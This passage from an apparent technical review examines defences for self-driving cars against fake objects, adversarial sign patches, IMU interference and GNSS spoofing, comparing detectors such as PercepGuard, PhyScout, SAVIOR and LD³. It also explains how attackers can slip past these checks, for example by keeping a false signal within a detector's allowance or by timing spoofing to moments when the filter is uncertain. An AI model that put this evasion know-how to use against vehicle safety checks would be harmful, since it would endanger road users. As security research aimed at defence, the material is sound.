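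The network wrongly flagged about 8% of genuine objects in Carla, with or without speeds. Man and colleagues think this is higher than the 5% on real video because their detector had learned from real photographs and did worse on simulated ones. Both rates are high for a car that passes hundreds of road users an hour. Some of the 5% may be harmless confusions, such as the network taking a bus for a truck, but they do not separate these out.

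### Tests on the road and by other researchers

For the road tests, Man and colleagues fixed a 40-inch monitor to the back of a pickup truck and drove behind it with a dashcam, in a car park and on a campus street. In other runs they used a small projector instead. They showed photographs of people and stop signs, and patterned patches like those in the simulation. People drove both vehicles, and the researchers ran the detector and PercepGuard on the recordings afterwards, so the fake objects never caused a car to brake.

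PercepGuard flagged 43 of the 45 attacks. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at only 2 mph (3 km/h), a normal speed for a pedestrian. With so few attacks, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 85% to over 99%. The tests also used the small patches, which PercepGuard had flagged nearly every time in simulation. The researchers estimate that a screen big enough for the larger patches would cost about $40,000.

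The network in these tests had learned only from simulated driving. When the researchers ran a Carla-trained network on the real BDD100K videos, it flagged 17% of the genuine objects. They give no false positive rate for the road tests, so it is unclear how many real cars and people the program would have flagged there.

Other researchers have had mixed results with PercepGuard. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) proposes a rival defence and compares the two on 147 tracks of cars that an attack had caused a detector to classify as pedestrians. PercepGuard's F1 score, which combines the share of fakes it flags with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.781 out of 1, while the rival's three versions scored between 0.812 and 0.834. The attack in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) shifts boxes slightly to mislead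 the software that predicts where a vehicle will go, but does not change the class. PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 such scenes, as expected, since the class was correct and the track still fitted it.

*FlyTrap* (2025), a study of drones that follow a target by camera, reports the worst result. An attack designed to evade PercepGuard cut its detection rate to 2.8%, lower than the rate at which it wrongly flags genuine objects. Drones move differently from cars, so the figure doesn't transfer directly, but it shows how much a learned check's detection rate can fall when an attacker optimises against it. A check based on the distance formula is easier to predict. An attacker can't change how far the car has travelled, but can still distort the boxes, as the adaptive patches did.

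### Falsified speed data

Faking the car's speed is harder than faking an image. Man and colleagues point out that an attacker must get within a few centimetres of the car to disturb a wheel-speed sensor from outside. They don't consider attackers who have broken into the car's internal network and could alter the speed messages directly, because such attackers might take over the whole car anyway.

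In their own road tests, however, they took the speed from the dashcam's GPS receiver rather than the wheels, so anyone able to send false satellite signals could in principle have changed it from a distance. The source of the speed therefore matters as much as its accuracy. A car that compares its wheel speed with its accelerometers and its satellite speed would notice a large falsification. To make the 0.3 m image pass as a full-size sign, for example, an attacker would have to make a car travelling at 72 km/h report 180 km/h.

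### Ignoring what stands still

Subtracting the car's own speed also shows which objects are stationary, just as it can reveal that a supposed pedestrian is moving at 72 km/h. Some systems then ignore the stationary objects. Signs, bridges, barriers and the road surface all return radar echoes with a ground speed near zero, but so does a broken-down car. *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (2021), which looks for false echoes, counts a radar return as moving only if its speed after this subtraction is above a threshold. It leaves out stationary returns because stationary false echoes can't be told apart from reflections off the ground. *SAFERad* (2025) describes filtering radar points by whether they are static as a common strategy in object detection.

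Ford uses a rule of this kind in its adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. The rule came to light after two fatal crashes in 2024. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes both. In San Antonio, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit a stopped Hyundai at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) and pushed it into a stopped Toyota, killing the drivers of both stopped cars. Both crashes happened at night with the Fords in hands-free mode, and neither the Fords nor their drivers braked.

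According to the NTSB, Ford designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is going faster than 65 mph (105 km/h). The rule covers only vehicles that the sensors have never measured as moving, so it doesn't apply to a car that brakes to a halt in view. Ford said that it wanted to avoid sudden braking for signs, overpasses and bridge supports that the sensors mistake for stopped vehicles. The owner's manual does not mention the rule. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) describes the same design but gives the threshold as 62 mph (100 km/h). NHTSA reviewed 32 crashes and 2,004 other reports about Ford vehicles, and noted a trend of complaints that the cruise control had not slowed for stopped or slow vehicles.

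The crashes do not show how much harm the rule did by itself. The NTSB mainly blamed the drivers, who were distracted and, in Philadelphia, also impaired by alcohol. In the San Antonio crash, it listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the stopped car as a contributing cause. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that can respond to stationary vehicles at any speed, but only if radar and camera data together give a high level of confidence. The NTSB concluded that this system probably could not handle a stationary vehicle at night and at motorway speed.

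The geometry helps to explain why Ford set its cutoff at high speed. A car travelling at 74.7 mph needs about 186 m to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 m/s². At that distance, a stopped car 1.5 m tall fills fewer than 10 pixels in the 1,200-pixel camera, and its image has grown by 0.8 pixels in the previous half-second. Half-pixel errors in the two boxes could hide all of that growth. The camera therefore can't use the car's speed to confirm the object's size in time for gentle braking, and the radar can't easily tell a stopped car from an overpass.

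A check against the car's own speed can do harm if the software deletes any object that fails it. The check can show that a "person" on the back of a truck is not a person, but the truck is still there. Man and colleagues therefore recommend that PercepGuard report an anomaly to the planning software and not tell it to ignore the object.

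## Using inertial sensors to predict where a fixed object should appear next

The distance formula treats an object as one box beside a straight road. If the software also has the car's rate of turn from the gyroscopes in the IMU, it can predict where each point on a fixed object should appear in the next image, even when the road bends. It can then compare the prediction with the actual image.

### Predicting the next image

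The software first calculates the change in the car's *pose* (its position and orientation) between two images. The distance the car moves forward is its speed multiplied by the time between the images, and the angle it turns is its rate of turn multiplied by the same time.

The software also picks out *keypoints* in each image. These are small, distinctive details, such as the corner of a sign or a window, that it can find again in the next image. Two images taken from different places give two lines of sight to the same keypoint, and the keypoint lies where the lines cross. *Triangulation* calculates this crossing point and gives its position relative to the camera as *X* metres to the right, *Y* metres down and *Z* metres ahead.

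When the car moves again, each fixed point has a new position relative to the camera:

**M**₂ = **R** **M**₁ + **t**

Here **M**₁ and **M**₂ hold the point's three coordinates before and after the move, the matrix **R** accounts for the car's turn, and **t** accounts for its change of position. If the car drives *d* metres straight ahead, *X* and *Y* stay the same and *Z* shrinks by *d*. The pinhole model converts the new coordinates into a predicted place in the image, in pixels from the centre:

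*x̂* = *fX*₂ / *Z*₂ and *ŷ* = *fY*₂ / *Z*₂

If the software then finds the keypoint at (*x*, *y*), the gap between the two places is

*e* = √((*x* − *x̂*)² + (*y* − *ŷ*)²)

This gap is the *reprojection error*. Programs usually average it over many points.

In a camera with a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a sign 40 m ahead and 4 m to the right appears 120 pixels to the right of the image centre. After the car drives 10 m straight ahead, the sign should appear 160 pixels to the right. If the car then turns 2° to the right, the sign shifts left to about 118 pixels. Software that ignored the turn would be off by about 42 pixels and might mistake a genuine sign for a fake.

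The software needs two images to work out a point's position, so those two provide little check on it. The third image is usually the first that can show the position is wrong.

### Checking the motion and checking the detection

A large reprojection error can have two causes. If the estimate of the car's motion is wrong, the predictions are wrong all over the image. If the motion is right but the software has the wrong distance for one object, only the predictions for points on that object are wrong. The software therefore needs to test the motion estimate across the whole image and test each object's distance separately inside its box.

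PhyScout, a program from a team based mainly at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, includes both tests. In *PhyScout* (2024), Xu, Deng and colleagues tried the program with Apollo 7.0, an open-source driving system, in the Carla simulator, falsifying one piece of information at a time.

| What the researchers falsified | PhyScout raises an alarm when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The car's position, which jumps to another place | The position jumps but the error across the image stays low | The jump score rose from 4 to 60, against a threshold of 20 |
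| The car's position, which drifts sideways | The error across the image is high | The error reached 132, against a threshold of 40 |
| An object that isn't there | The error inside its box is high | The error passed the threshold of 10 |
| An object that is there, which they removed | The box vanishes but the error where it should be stays low | The error stayed below 10 |
| An object's class, from car to bird | The class changes but the error inside the box stays low | The error stayed below 10 |

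The whole-image test uses the camera to check the other sensors. PhyScout predicts the image from the motion that the IMU or satellite receiver reports, and raises an alarm if the real image doesn't match. It works out the car's actual motion from the images alone, a method called *visual odometry*, so a false IMU signal can't corrupt both sides of the comparison.

When the detector reports a new object, PhyScout assigns the detected distance to the keypoints inside the object's box and checks whether they land where they should. When an object disappears from the detector's output, PhyScout predicts where its box should be from its last known movement, and treats the object as still present if the keypoints are still there.

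The rules for vanishing objects and changed classes assume that the earlier detection was right. If a detector wrongly labels a shadow as a car in one image but not in the next, the shadow's keypoints are still where PhyScout predicts them, so its rule would wrongly treat this as someone hiding a car. Similarly, if a detector first labels the back of a lorry as a person and then corrects the class, PhyScout cannot tell which class was right.

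### How fast and how reliable

PhyScout took 55 to 75 milliseconds on average to detect each type of falsification, and spent more than 90% of that time finding keypoints. It needed only an ordinary processor and used about 8% of it. In Apollo, false data took 208 milliseconds to get from detection to the controls, so PhyScout could signal the control software to ignore a command before it took effect. A false alarm could make the software ignore a command to brake for a real pedestrian.

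The simulated attacks were simpler than real ones. Xu and colleagues changed the data inside the driving software and showed nothing to the camera. The false object was just a box, and the keypoints inside it belonged to kerbs much further away, so the error was bound to be large. The false drift was also rapid, at 0.2 m per image for ten images, which is 2 m/s sideways even at ten images a second. The researchers also chose the thresholds from the gap between normal and falsified runs in five simulated scenes, so the thresholds separated similar runs well, as expected.

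PhyScout then ran on a small wheeled robot, which drove indoors at 1 m/s towards a stop sign 5 m away. Some signs carried a printed pattern that stops a detector from recognising them. PhyScout flagged all of the altered signs and none of the normal ones, but the test had only twenty trials, at walking pace and in good light, and didn't include any fake objects.

*Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry*, a later paper by three of the same researchers, Xu, Deng and Zhang, extends the method to other robots. They report that it detected 99.5% of attacks in simulation, taking 64 to 82 milliseconds. The attacks falsified motion or position, hid objects or changed their class. None added a phantom object, so the 99.5% doesn't apply to that kind of attack. The researchers ran ten simulations for each attack in each setting, a few hundred at most.

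The 99.5% also leaves out fog, where the detection rate was zero. PercepGuard, the track-based check described earlier, also scored zero in fog. Fog removes keypoints and makes the boxes flicker, and Xu and colleagues blame part of the failure on the object detector. False alarms also occurred on simulated motorways, where high speed meant fewer keypoints stayed in view long enough to be reliable. Xu and colleagues don't report a rate for these false alarms, which is a serious gap.

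### Flat images and printed fakes

A phantom projected onto the road fails the test inside the box if the software assumes that the figure is standing up. The figure in the earlier example is 1.75 m long, and its near end is 10 m from a camera 1.5 m above the road. If it were upright at 10 m, the keypoint at its head would move from 153 to 306 pixels below the horizon as the car drove 5 m. But the head lies on the road, 11.75 m away at the start, so its keypoint moves only to 267 pixels. The error is about 40 pixels after 5 m, but less than 3 pixels after the first metre.

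The test also works on an image that is the wrong size. A 0.3 m picture of a sign, 20 m away, looks like a standard 0.75 m sign 50 m away. If the picture is 3 m to the side of the car's path, it starts 180 pixels from the centre of the camera image. After the car has driven 2 m, a standard sign that started at the same point in the image, 50 m away, would have moved to 188 pixels, but the picture has moved to 200. This 12-pixel gap is much easier to measure than the difference in height, which is about one pixel. The gap is about ten times as large because the picture is ten times as far from the car's path as it is tall.

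Distant objects straight ahead move little in the image. When the car drives *d* metres straight ahead, a point's distance from the image centre grows by the factor *Z* / (*Z* − *d*), where *Z* is the point's initial depth in metres, so a point at the centre doesn't move. A keypoint 10 pixels from the centre on an object 50 m away moves 0.4 pixels while the car drives 2 m. A fake object in the car's own lane is therefore harder to test at long range than one on the pavement, although it is more dangerous.

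A full-size printed sign on a post passes the check. Its keypoints are on a real board that stays in one place, so the predicted and observed points agree as well as they do for a genuine sign. In the robot experiments, printed patterns on a sign hardly changed the error, and Xu and colleagues explain that a pattern fixed to something in the scene is part of the scene. This helps when someone has altered a sign to hide it, because the low error shows that the sign is still there, but it also means that the check cannot detect a sign that someone has added.

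A still picture on a television screen has keypoints as fixed as those on a printed sign. A film of a walking pedestrian does move, but the software has to allow for movement because real pedestrians move too. It takes the object's movement from the car's own perception system, so the test partly checks that system against itself.

Xu and colleagues considered adaptive attackers. In a KITTI image of a car waiting at a traffic light, they shifted keypoints by 15 pixels each and had to shift more than 62% of them before the error changed enough to matter. They also designed patches to raise the error, which averaged between 3.4 and 4.7 with the patches in place. Both experiments tried to cause false alarms. An attacker who wants the system to accept a fake object needs a low error instead, and a solid fake produces one without special effort. Xu and colleagues exclude this attacker by assuming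 that attackers will avoid large or obvious changes to a scene.

### When the car's own motion is wrong

The prediction is only as good as the estimate of the car's turn. Suppose the gyroscope reads 0.1° per second while the car is driving straight. The software expects a sign 100 m ahead to slide sideways in the image as the car "turns". The sign doesn't slide, so the software calculates that it must be moving:

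100 m × tan(0.1°) per second = 0.17 m/s

A gyroscope error that makes a fixed sign 10 m away seem to move at 0.02 m/s would make one 100 m away seem to move at about 0.2 m/s. A check that expects signs to stand still might flag the farther sign. For a fixed object at 100 m to seem to move at walking speed, about 1.4 m/s, the gyroscope would have to be wrong by 0.8° per second.

A turning error shifts near and far points by about the same number of pixels, here 2 pixels per second, so software can recognise it in the whole-image test and correct it from the images. But the estimate of the car's motion then depends on the camera, which is the sensor being tested. If most of the keypoints are on something moving, such as a lorry that fills the view, the correction may be wrong.

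Errors of this kind matter little over short periods. For the 0.3 m picture, the 12-pixel gap appeared after a tenth of a second at 20 m/s, and a gyroscope error would have to be about 6° per second to hide it. Over longer periods, the errors add up. A constant error of 0.1° per second turns the estimated heading by 1° in ten seconds, and the stored position of a sign 100 m ahead would then be off by 1.7 m.

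Accelerometers drift too, and they can't distinguish gravity from a change of speed. An uncorrected slope of 1° looks like an acceleration of 0.17 m/s², which becomes a speed error of 0.5 m/s in three seconds, so a car can rely on its accelerometers during a short skid but not for a whole journey. A gyroscope's bias is easier to correct, because a car stopped at a red light isn't turning and any rotation the gyroscope measures then is error.

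Sound can also make an IMU report movement that isn't happening, by shaking the tiny moving parts in its sensors at the frequency at which they naturally vibrate. Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, cite earlier experiments in which sound made accelerometers report false movement and others in which it affected gyroscopes in drones. They write that attackers have learned to do this from further away and with more control over the false readings. That makes an IMU easier to reach from outside the car than a wheel-speed sensor.

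### Checking the motion sensors against a model of the car

The car can check its motion sensors without the camera. Akowuah and Kong define a *physical invariant* as a property that always holds for a physical system, because the system changes only as physical laws allow. For a car, one such property links the steering angle to the rate of turn. SAVIOR, the detector that Quinonez and colleagues built, predicts it with these equations:

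*β* = arctan( tan *δ* · *l*ᵣ / (*l*ᵣ + *l*𝒻) )

rate of turn = (*v* / *l*ᵣ) · sin *β*

Here *v* is the speed, *δ* is the angle of the front wheels, *l*𝒻 and *l*ᵣ are the distances from the car's centre of mass to its front and rear axles, and *β* is the angle between the car's heading and the direction it is moving. A car doing 20 m/s, with its axles 2.7 m apart and its centre of mass halfway between them, should turn at about 7.4° per second if its front wheels point 1° to the left.

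A real car never matches the equations exactly, because tyres slip and sensors are noisy. SAVIOR therefore doesn't raise an alarm over a single difference. It keeps a running total, the *cumulative sum*:

new *S* = max(0, *S* + |*r*| − *b*)

The *residual* *r* is the difference between the measured and predicted values, and *b* is an allowance for normal errors. SAVIOR raises an alarm when *S* passes a threshold. If the allowance is 0.2° per second and the threshold is 2, normal residuals of 0.1 keep *S* at zero. A false signal that adds 0.5° per second raises *S* by 0.3 at each reading, so *S* passes the threshold at the seventh reading. With a reading every 20 milliseconds, that takes 0.14 seconds.

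An attacker who stays within the allowance never triggers the alarm. In this example, a false turn of 0.2° per second could continue indefinitely and would make a sign 100 m away seem to move sideways at 0.35 m/s. Quinonez and colleagues argue that no such check can be perfect, because a system whose behaviour could be predicted exactly wouldn't need sensors. They therefore judged SAVIOR partly by how much harm an undetected attacker could do.

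Quinonez and colleagues tested SAVIOR on a drone and on a model rally car that followed a line with a camera. On the car, they checked measurements of its speed and of the line's position and angle, so the motion model served as a reference for the camera. They found that SAVIOR detected more attacks, took less time and raised fewer false alarms than an earlier detector, which used simpler equations and added up errors over a fixed period. When the attacker stayed below the alarm threshold, the drone also strayed less from its route with SAVIOR. SAVIOR used 5.4% of the drone's processor capacity and 2.3% of the model car's.

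SAVIOR can protect the motion estimate that the other tests depend on, but only while at least one trustworthy sensor or control signal remains. It doesn't test whether an object is real, and the paper doesn't show how it performs on a full-size car, whose tyres and load change from day to day.

### Signs that stay in memory

Some commercial cars already predict where a fixed sign should be, but they use the prediction to remember the sign rather than to check it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found this in three of the four popular cars they tested, all from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They chose the four from a list of five named models but did not say which ones.

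The researchers showed a parked car a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. In three of the four cars, the sign was still in memory after 60 seconds, whereas ordinary tracking keeps an object for at most about three seconds. A speed limit, for example, appeared on the display only as the car passed the sign's former position. The signs were on the roof of a car park, so no map could have supplied them. The cars must have stored each sign's position and tracked their own movement, although the researchers did not identify the sensors involved.

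Memory helps against attackers who want to hide a sign, since the car needs to recognise it only once on the approach. For someone who shows the car a false sign, one moment of success is enough. Suppose the approach has *m* moments at which the car could store a sign, and a trick works at each with probability *p*. The chances of success over the whole approach are then

hiding a real sign: *p*ᵐ

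making a false sign appear: 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

With five moments and a probability *p* of 50%, hiding a sign succeeds 3.1% of the time and showing a false one succeeds 96.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues report this difference as a gap of at least 93.8 percentage points, so their figure comes from a calculation and not from tests on cars. The gap falls to 50 points with two moments, and it also shrinks if *p* is near 0 or 1.

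The formulas multiply the probabilities as if the moments were independent. But a printed pattern that fools the car at 20 m will often fool it at 15 m too, which makes the real gap smaller. The researchers also estimated the two chances from photographs of printed stop signs, using detectors whose workings are public. When the attacker knew the detector, hiding a sign succeeded 45.1% of the time and faking one succeeded 87.6% of the time. When the attacker didn't, the rates were 12.4% and 64.2%. Counting single images and ignoring memory would have reversed the ranking, with hiding about three times as successful when the attacker knew the detector.

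The tests on actual cars covered only attacks that hide a sign. Wang and colleagues put printed patterns on stop signs and 25 mph signs, then drove past at 5 mph (8 km/h) three times for each of 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern. The car recognised the sign every time in 28 combinations. In the other two, which both used a stop sign and the same car, the pattern hid the sign every time.

Memory explains only part of this result. One car didn't remember signs for even 20 seconds, yet all six combinations also failed on it, probably because patterns designed for other detectors did not fool its own. The low speed also helped the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 m to a sign, but at 30 mph (48 km/h) it takes less than four, so it has far fewer chances to recognise the sign.

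A check against fake signs has to work at every moment, whereas a defence against hiding real ones needs to work only once. A sign that appears on a billboard for half a second may be gone before the car has driven far enough to measure its size. If the car stored the sign immediately, it would keep obeying a sign it could no longer test. It could avoid this by measuring the sign before storing it.

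The memory could also help to expose such a fake, since the car has already predicted where the sign should be. If the sign is missing, the software could triangulate the distance to whatever is there instead. A lorry in the way would be nearer than the sign, while a projection that has been switched off would leave the wall it fell on, at the same distance as before. PhyScout has no such check, and the three cars still had signs in memory that had disappeared a minute earlier. The check wouldn't catch a fake printed sign, which stays in place until the car has passed.

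## Using satellite positioning to place a detection on the map

Wheel speed and inertial sensors can show that a sign stands still, but not whether there should be a sign at that spot. To look the sign up on a map, the software needs the sign's position, which it calculates from the camera's measurement and the car's own position and heading. The car's position normally comes from satellite signals, which an attacker can falsify.

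### From the camera's measurement to a coordinate

Suppose the camera finds an object *Z* metres ahead of the car and *X* metres to its right. On the map, the car is *E* metres east and *N* metres north of a fixed point, and its heading *ψ* is the angle from north, counted clockwise. The object's coordinates are then

east = *E* + *Z* sin *ψ* + *X* cos *ψ*

north = *N* + *Z* cos *ψ* − *X* sin *ψ*

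The sines and cosines rotate the measurement from the car's axes to the map's. If a car with a heading of 30° detects a sign 60 m ahead and 4 m to its right, the sign is 33.5 m east and 50.0 m north of the car. The software also corrects for the fixed distance and direction between the camera and the satellite antenna.

If the car misjudges the distance to an object, it also gets the object's coordinate wrong. The 0.3 m picture that passed for a standard sign 50 m away would be placed 30 m beyond its real position. After the car had driven 10 m, the calculated coordinate would have moved 15 m towards the car. The car can detect that movement with odometry alone, and needs satellite positioning only to look up what the map shows at the coordinate.

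### How the errors add up

Suppose the satellite position is typically wrong by 1.5 m both along and across the road, the heading by 0.5° and the camera's distance by 5%. For an object 60 m ahead, the distance error amounts to 3 m along the road. The heading error swings the object sideways by 60 × tan 0.5° = 0.52 m. Independent errors partly cancel, so the software adds their squares and takes the square root:

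along the road: √(1.5² + 3²) = 3.4 m

across the road: √(1.5² + 0.52²) = 1.6 m

These are typical errors, and about one result in 20 will be off by more than twice as much in a given direction. The table repeats the calculation for other distances and for a receiver accurate to 0.1 m.

| Object's distance | Error with a 1.5 m receiver | Error with a 0.1 m receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 1.8 m along, 1.5 m across | 1.0 m along, 0.2 m across |
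| 60 m | 3.4 m along, 1.6 m across | 3.0 m along, 0.5 m across |
| 100 m | 5.2 m along, 1.7 m across | 5.0 m along, 0.9 m across |

A better satellite receiver greatly reduces the error in an object's position across the road, but has little effect along the road, where most of the error comes from the camera. Waiting until the car is closer reduces the error along the road with either receiver. Measuring the object in ten images instead of one reduces the camera's random errors, but satellite errors change slowly and shift all ten results the same way.

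Timing adds another error. If the software pairs an image with a position that is a tenth of a second old, a car travelling at 25 m/s places the object 2.5 m too far back. The car therefore has to use odometry to update each satellite position to the time of the image.

An error of 3.4 m by 1.6 m is small enough to match a sign to a pole if the poles are tens of metres apart, but it is often too large to tell which lane an object is in. If an object is in the middle of a lane 3.5 m wide, its calculated position would fall in that lane only about 73% of the time. Similarly, where a slip road runs a few metres from a motorway, the calculated position of a sign on the strip between them may not show which road it belongs to.

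The same tolerance helps an attacker, because a fake sign a few metres from a genuine one would match the genuine sign's map entry. The car would therefore have to compare what the two signs show.

### How accurate the car's position has to be

Steering by a map requires a much more accurate position than matching a sign to a pole. GPS World's *GNSS Spoofing Detection* cites what it calls an influential study that sets the required sideways position error below 20 cm on freeways and 10 cm on local streets, 95% of the time. City lanes can be as narrow as 2.7 m, which leaves less room for error. The 1.5 m receiver in the example would be accurate to within about 2.9 m 95% of the time, which is roughly 15 times the freeway limit and 30 times the local one.

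These limits apply to the car's own position. Placing an object 60 m ahead to within 10 cm would also require a heading accurate to about 0.1°.

Satellite positioning can be accurate enough to place a detection on the map if the receiver gets corrections for errors in the signals. *Multimodal In-Vehicle Sensor Fusion for Cyber-Secured Autonomous Navigation* (Rahman, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) lists the accuracy of the receiver in the researchers' test car as 1.5 m in its simplest mode, 40 to 60 cm with basic corrections and 1 to 2.5 cm with the best ones. The calculation method also affects accuracy. When the researchers processed raw GPS signals with their own software and no live corrections, the positions were off by 7.4 m on average and 37 m at worst.

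Driverless cars can also match lidar and camera measurements to an HD map. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses. A GPS World article notes that heavy rain, dense fog or snow can prevent this matching. Satellite positioning works in bad weather, and the article reports precise positions more than 97% of the time in urban areas when a receiver uses both the signal's carrier wave and inertial sensors.

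### How the car combines satellites, inertial sensors and lidar

Most driverless cars combine several sources of position. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, surveyed 18 papers on such systems from robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019, and 14 of them used a *Kalman filter*. This method first predicts the car's position from the inertial sensors, and then corrects the prediction with each new satellite or lidar measurement. For a position along one line, the correction is

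*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

new position = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

where *P* is the variance of the prediction (its typical error squared) and *R* is the variance of the measurement. *K* is the share of the disagreement that the filter accepts. If the prediction is typically wrong by 0.1 m and a satellite reading by 0.5 m, *K* is about 0.04, so a reading that is 0.9 m off moves the position by only 3.5 cm. A lidar measurement accurate to 5 cm has a *K* of 0.8 against the same prediction, so the next one largely undoes the mistake.

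The filter usually also has an outlier test. It discards a measurement, or uses only part of it, if

(measurement − prediction)² / (*P* + *R*) > 3.841

Genuine measurements should exceed this limit about 5% of the time. In the example, the filter would discard any satellite reading more than 1 m from the prediction.

Both protections weaken when the prediction becomes uncertain. If its typical error grows to 0.5 m, perhaps because several lidar measurements were poor, *K* rises to 0.5 and the same false reading moves the position by 45 cm. The outlier limit also widens to about 1.4 m.

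### Slow false drifts

GNSS spoofing is possible because civilian satellite signals traditionally carried nothing to prove their origin. Europe's Galileo system now has an authentication service, and the United States has designed one for GPS. But according to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues, 2026), the vast majority of self-driving vehicles in use have receivers that cannot process the new signals. GPS World reports that when the security company Regulus Cyber spoofed the position of a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot, the car slowed suddenly and veered off the main road.

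A driverless car that uses lidar as well as satellite positioning should be harder to mislead with false satellite signals. *Drift with Devil* tests this on the positioning software of Apollo, a self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Even when Shen and colleagues searched for the strongest false signal, 71% of attempts moved the calculated position by less than 50 cm. It would have taken more than 90 cm to drive the car off the road, and 2.4 m to put it in the opposite lane.

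In a few cases, however, the false position grew exponentially until it dominated the filter, which then rejected the genuine lidar measurements as outliers. The researchers call this the *take-over effect*. It happened when sensor noise and small errors had left the filter unusually uncertain. An attacker can't predict or control these moments, so their attack, FusionRipper, waits for one. They tested it on six recorded drives, with two minutes per attempt. For every drive, some choice of settings gave success rates of at least 97% for leaving the road and 91.3% for entering the wrong lane. When the researchers had to choose the settings in advance, without knowing which would work best, the averages were 84.2% and 80.7%.

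These tests changed the satellite-derived positions in recorded data and involved no radio signals. They also assume that an attacker can follow the car and track its true position closely. The results show a weakness in the filter, but not how often a real attack would succeed.

In *The Ghost Navigator* (2025), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues report that the filter is also easier to mislead when a car accelerates or cruises at high speed, because the prediction step depends on acceleration and rate of turn. Attacking at such moments raised the success rate from FusionRipper's 59.5% to 82% for making the car leave the road, and from FusionRipper's 45.5% to 73.5% for moving it into the wrong lane. Both FusionRipper figures are far below the rates in the 2020 paper, so success depends heavily on the drive and the settings. The researchers tested three fusion systems and also report trials on real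 vehicles.

A false drift of 2.4 m can be fatal for steering but makes little difference to a sign check that already allows for errors of several metres. To make a fake sign match a map entry 50 m away, an attacker would have to shift the car's measured position by about 50 m, which is easier to detect and would also make genuine signs seem to be in the wrong place. Cars with an ordinary receiver and no lidar are more exposed to large shifts because they have no second position measurement to compare with the first.

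### Comparing the satellite position with the car's own motion

The car's motion sensors can directly check the satellite receiver, since a car that has moved 10 m should have satellite positions 10 m apart. Rahman and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the distance travelled in each second from speed, acceleration and rate of turn. In normal driving, its typical error was 2 cm and its largest was 6 cm. The system raises an alarm if the distance between satellite positions differs from the prediction by more than a threshold. A second test compares left and right turns in the satellite track with those from the gyroscope, and a third checks whether the satellite positions and the motion sensors both show the car moving or both show it standing still.

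The team tried this in a Toyota Camry on and around a university campus. They replaced the coordinates in the car's database while it drove, rather than transmitting false signals. The program detected all three attempts to shift the car's reported position to a neighbouring street and all six in which the false track turned the wrong way. For wrong turns, 95 to 96% of its alarms were correct.

All nine fakes changed the car's apparent route abruptly. The distance test is much weaker against a sideways drift. If a car travels at 10 m/s while its reported position drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s, the reported distance is √(10² + 0.5²) = 10.01 m per second. The extra 1 cm or so is smaller than the network's typical error, yet the reported position would cross a 3.5 m lane in seven seconds. The turn test would probably miss the drift too, because the track's direction changes by only 3°.

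The speed in these tests came from a combined satellite and inertial unit, not from the wheels. Changing coordinates in a database does not affect that speed, but an actual false satellite signal could have altered both the position and the speed used to check it. Rahman and colleagues say that a speedometer could supply the speed instead, and a car that uses this check should get its speed that way.

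GPS World describes a more sensitive way to compare satellite signals with inertial sensor readings. Bumps in the road and small steering movements shake the antenna by amounts that an attacker can't predict to within a centimetre. The inertial sensors measure this shaking, and genuine carrier waves show the same movement to within millimetres when the antenna has a clear view of the sky. A false signal can follow the car's overall path but can't reproduce the shaking. In cities, reflections from buildings also disturb the carrier wave, so the threshold for flagging a false signal has to be based on recordings of normal city driving. The article argues that this check suits cars better than one that needs several antennas, which carmakers dislike because of their cost and air resistance.

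### Comparing the position with the lane lines

A car can measure its distance from the centre of its lane with a camera, or calculate it from a map and its estimated position. If the two results differ by more than normal errors allow, one of them is wrong. Shen, Luo and colleagues used this comparison to build a detector called LD³, described in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023).

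LD³ applies SAVIOR's cumulative sum to the difference between the two distances, with an allowance of 0.6 m and an alarm threshold of 0.1 m, so a single difference of more than 0.7 m is enough to cause an alarm. LD³ tests the combined position rather than the raw satellite reading because normal satellite errors would cause many false alarms.

The researchers simulated FusionRipper attacks from 562 starting points on recorded drives and adjusted the lane measurements to match the car's simulated movement. LD³ detected every attack with no false alarms, on average before the car was half a metre off course. However, the 562 attacks come from only four drives, and the researchers chose the allowance and threshold to work well on those drives. On a separate night-time recording, LD³ detected the attacks on all 98 attacked stretches of road and raised no false alarms on 98 normal stretches, though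 with that few normal stretches the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%.

SAVIOR did only slightly better than guessing on the four daytime drives. Its equations work for drones and model cars, but on a drive with many bends their predictions for a full-size car were off by more than a metre after one second. A shift of about that size can be enough for an attack on a car to succeed.

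Detecting an attack wasn't enough to prevent harm. On one motorway drive, when the car braked but kept steering by the false position, more than three-quarters of the attacks still took it past the attacker's target. LD³ therefore stops the car in its lane, steering by a mixture of the two sources that gives less weight to whichever shows the car farther from the lane centre. In simulated attacks, every car stopped inside its lane. The software doesn't need to know which source is false. However, a false alarm would stop the car in moving traffic.

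In car park tests with a full-size vehicle platform driving at 2 or 4 m/s, LD³ stopped the vehicle near the centre of a marked lane, while without LD³ it drifted more than 2 m. The lane lines came from the map and the unaltered position, so the tests checked the steering and braking but not lane detection by camera.

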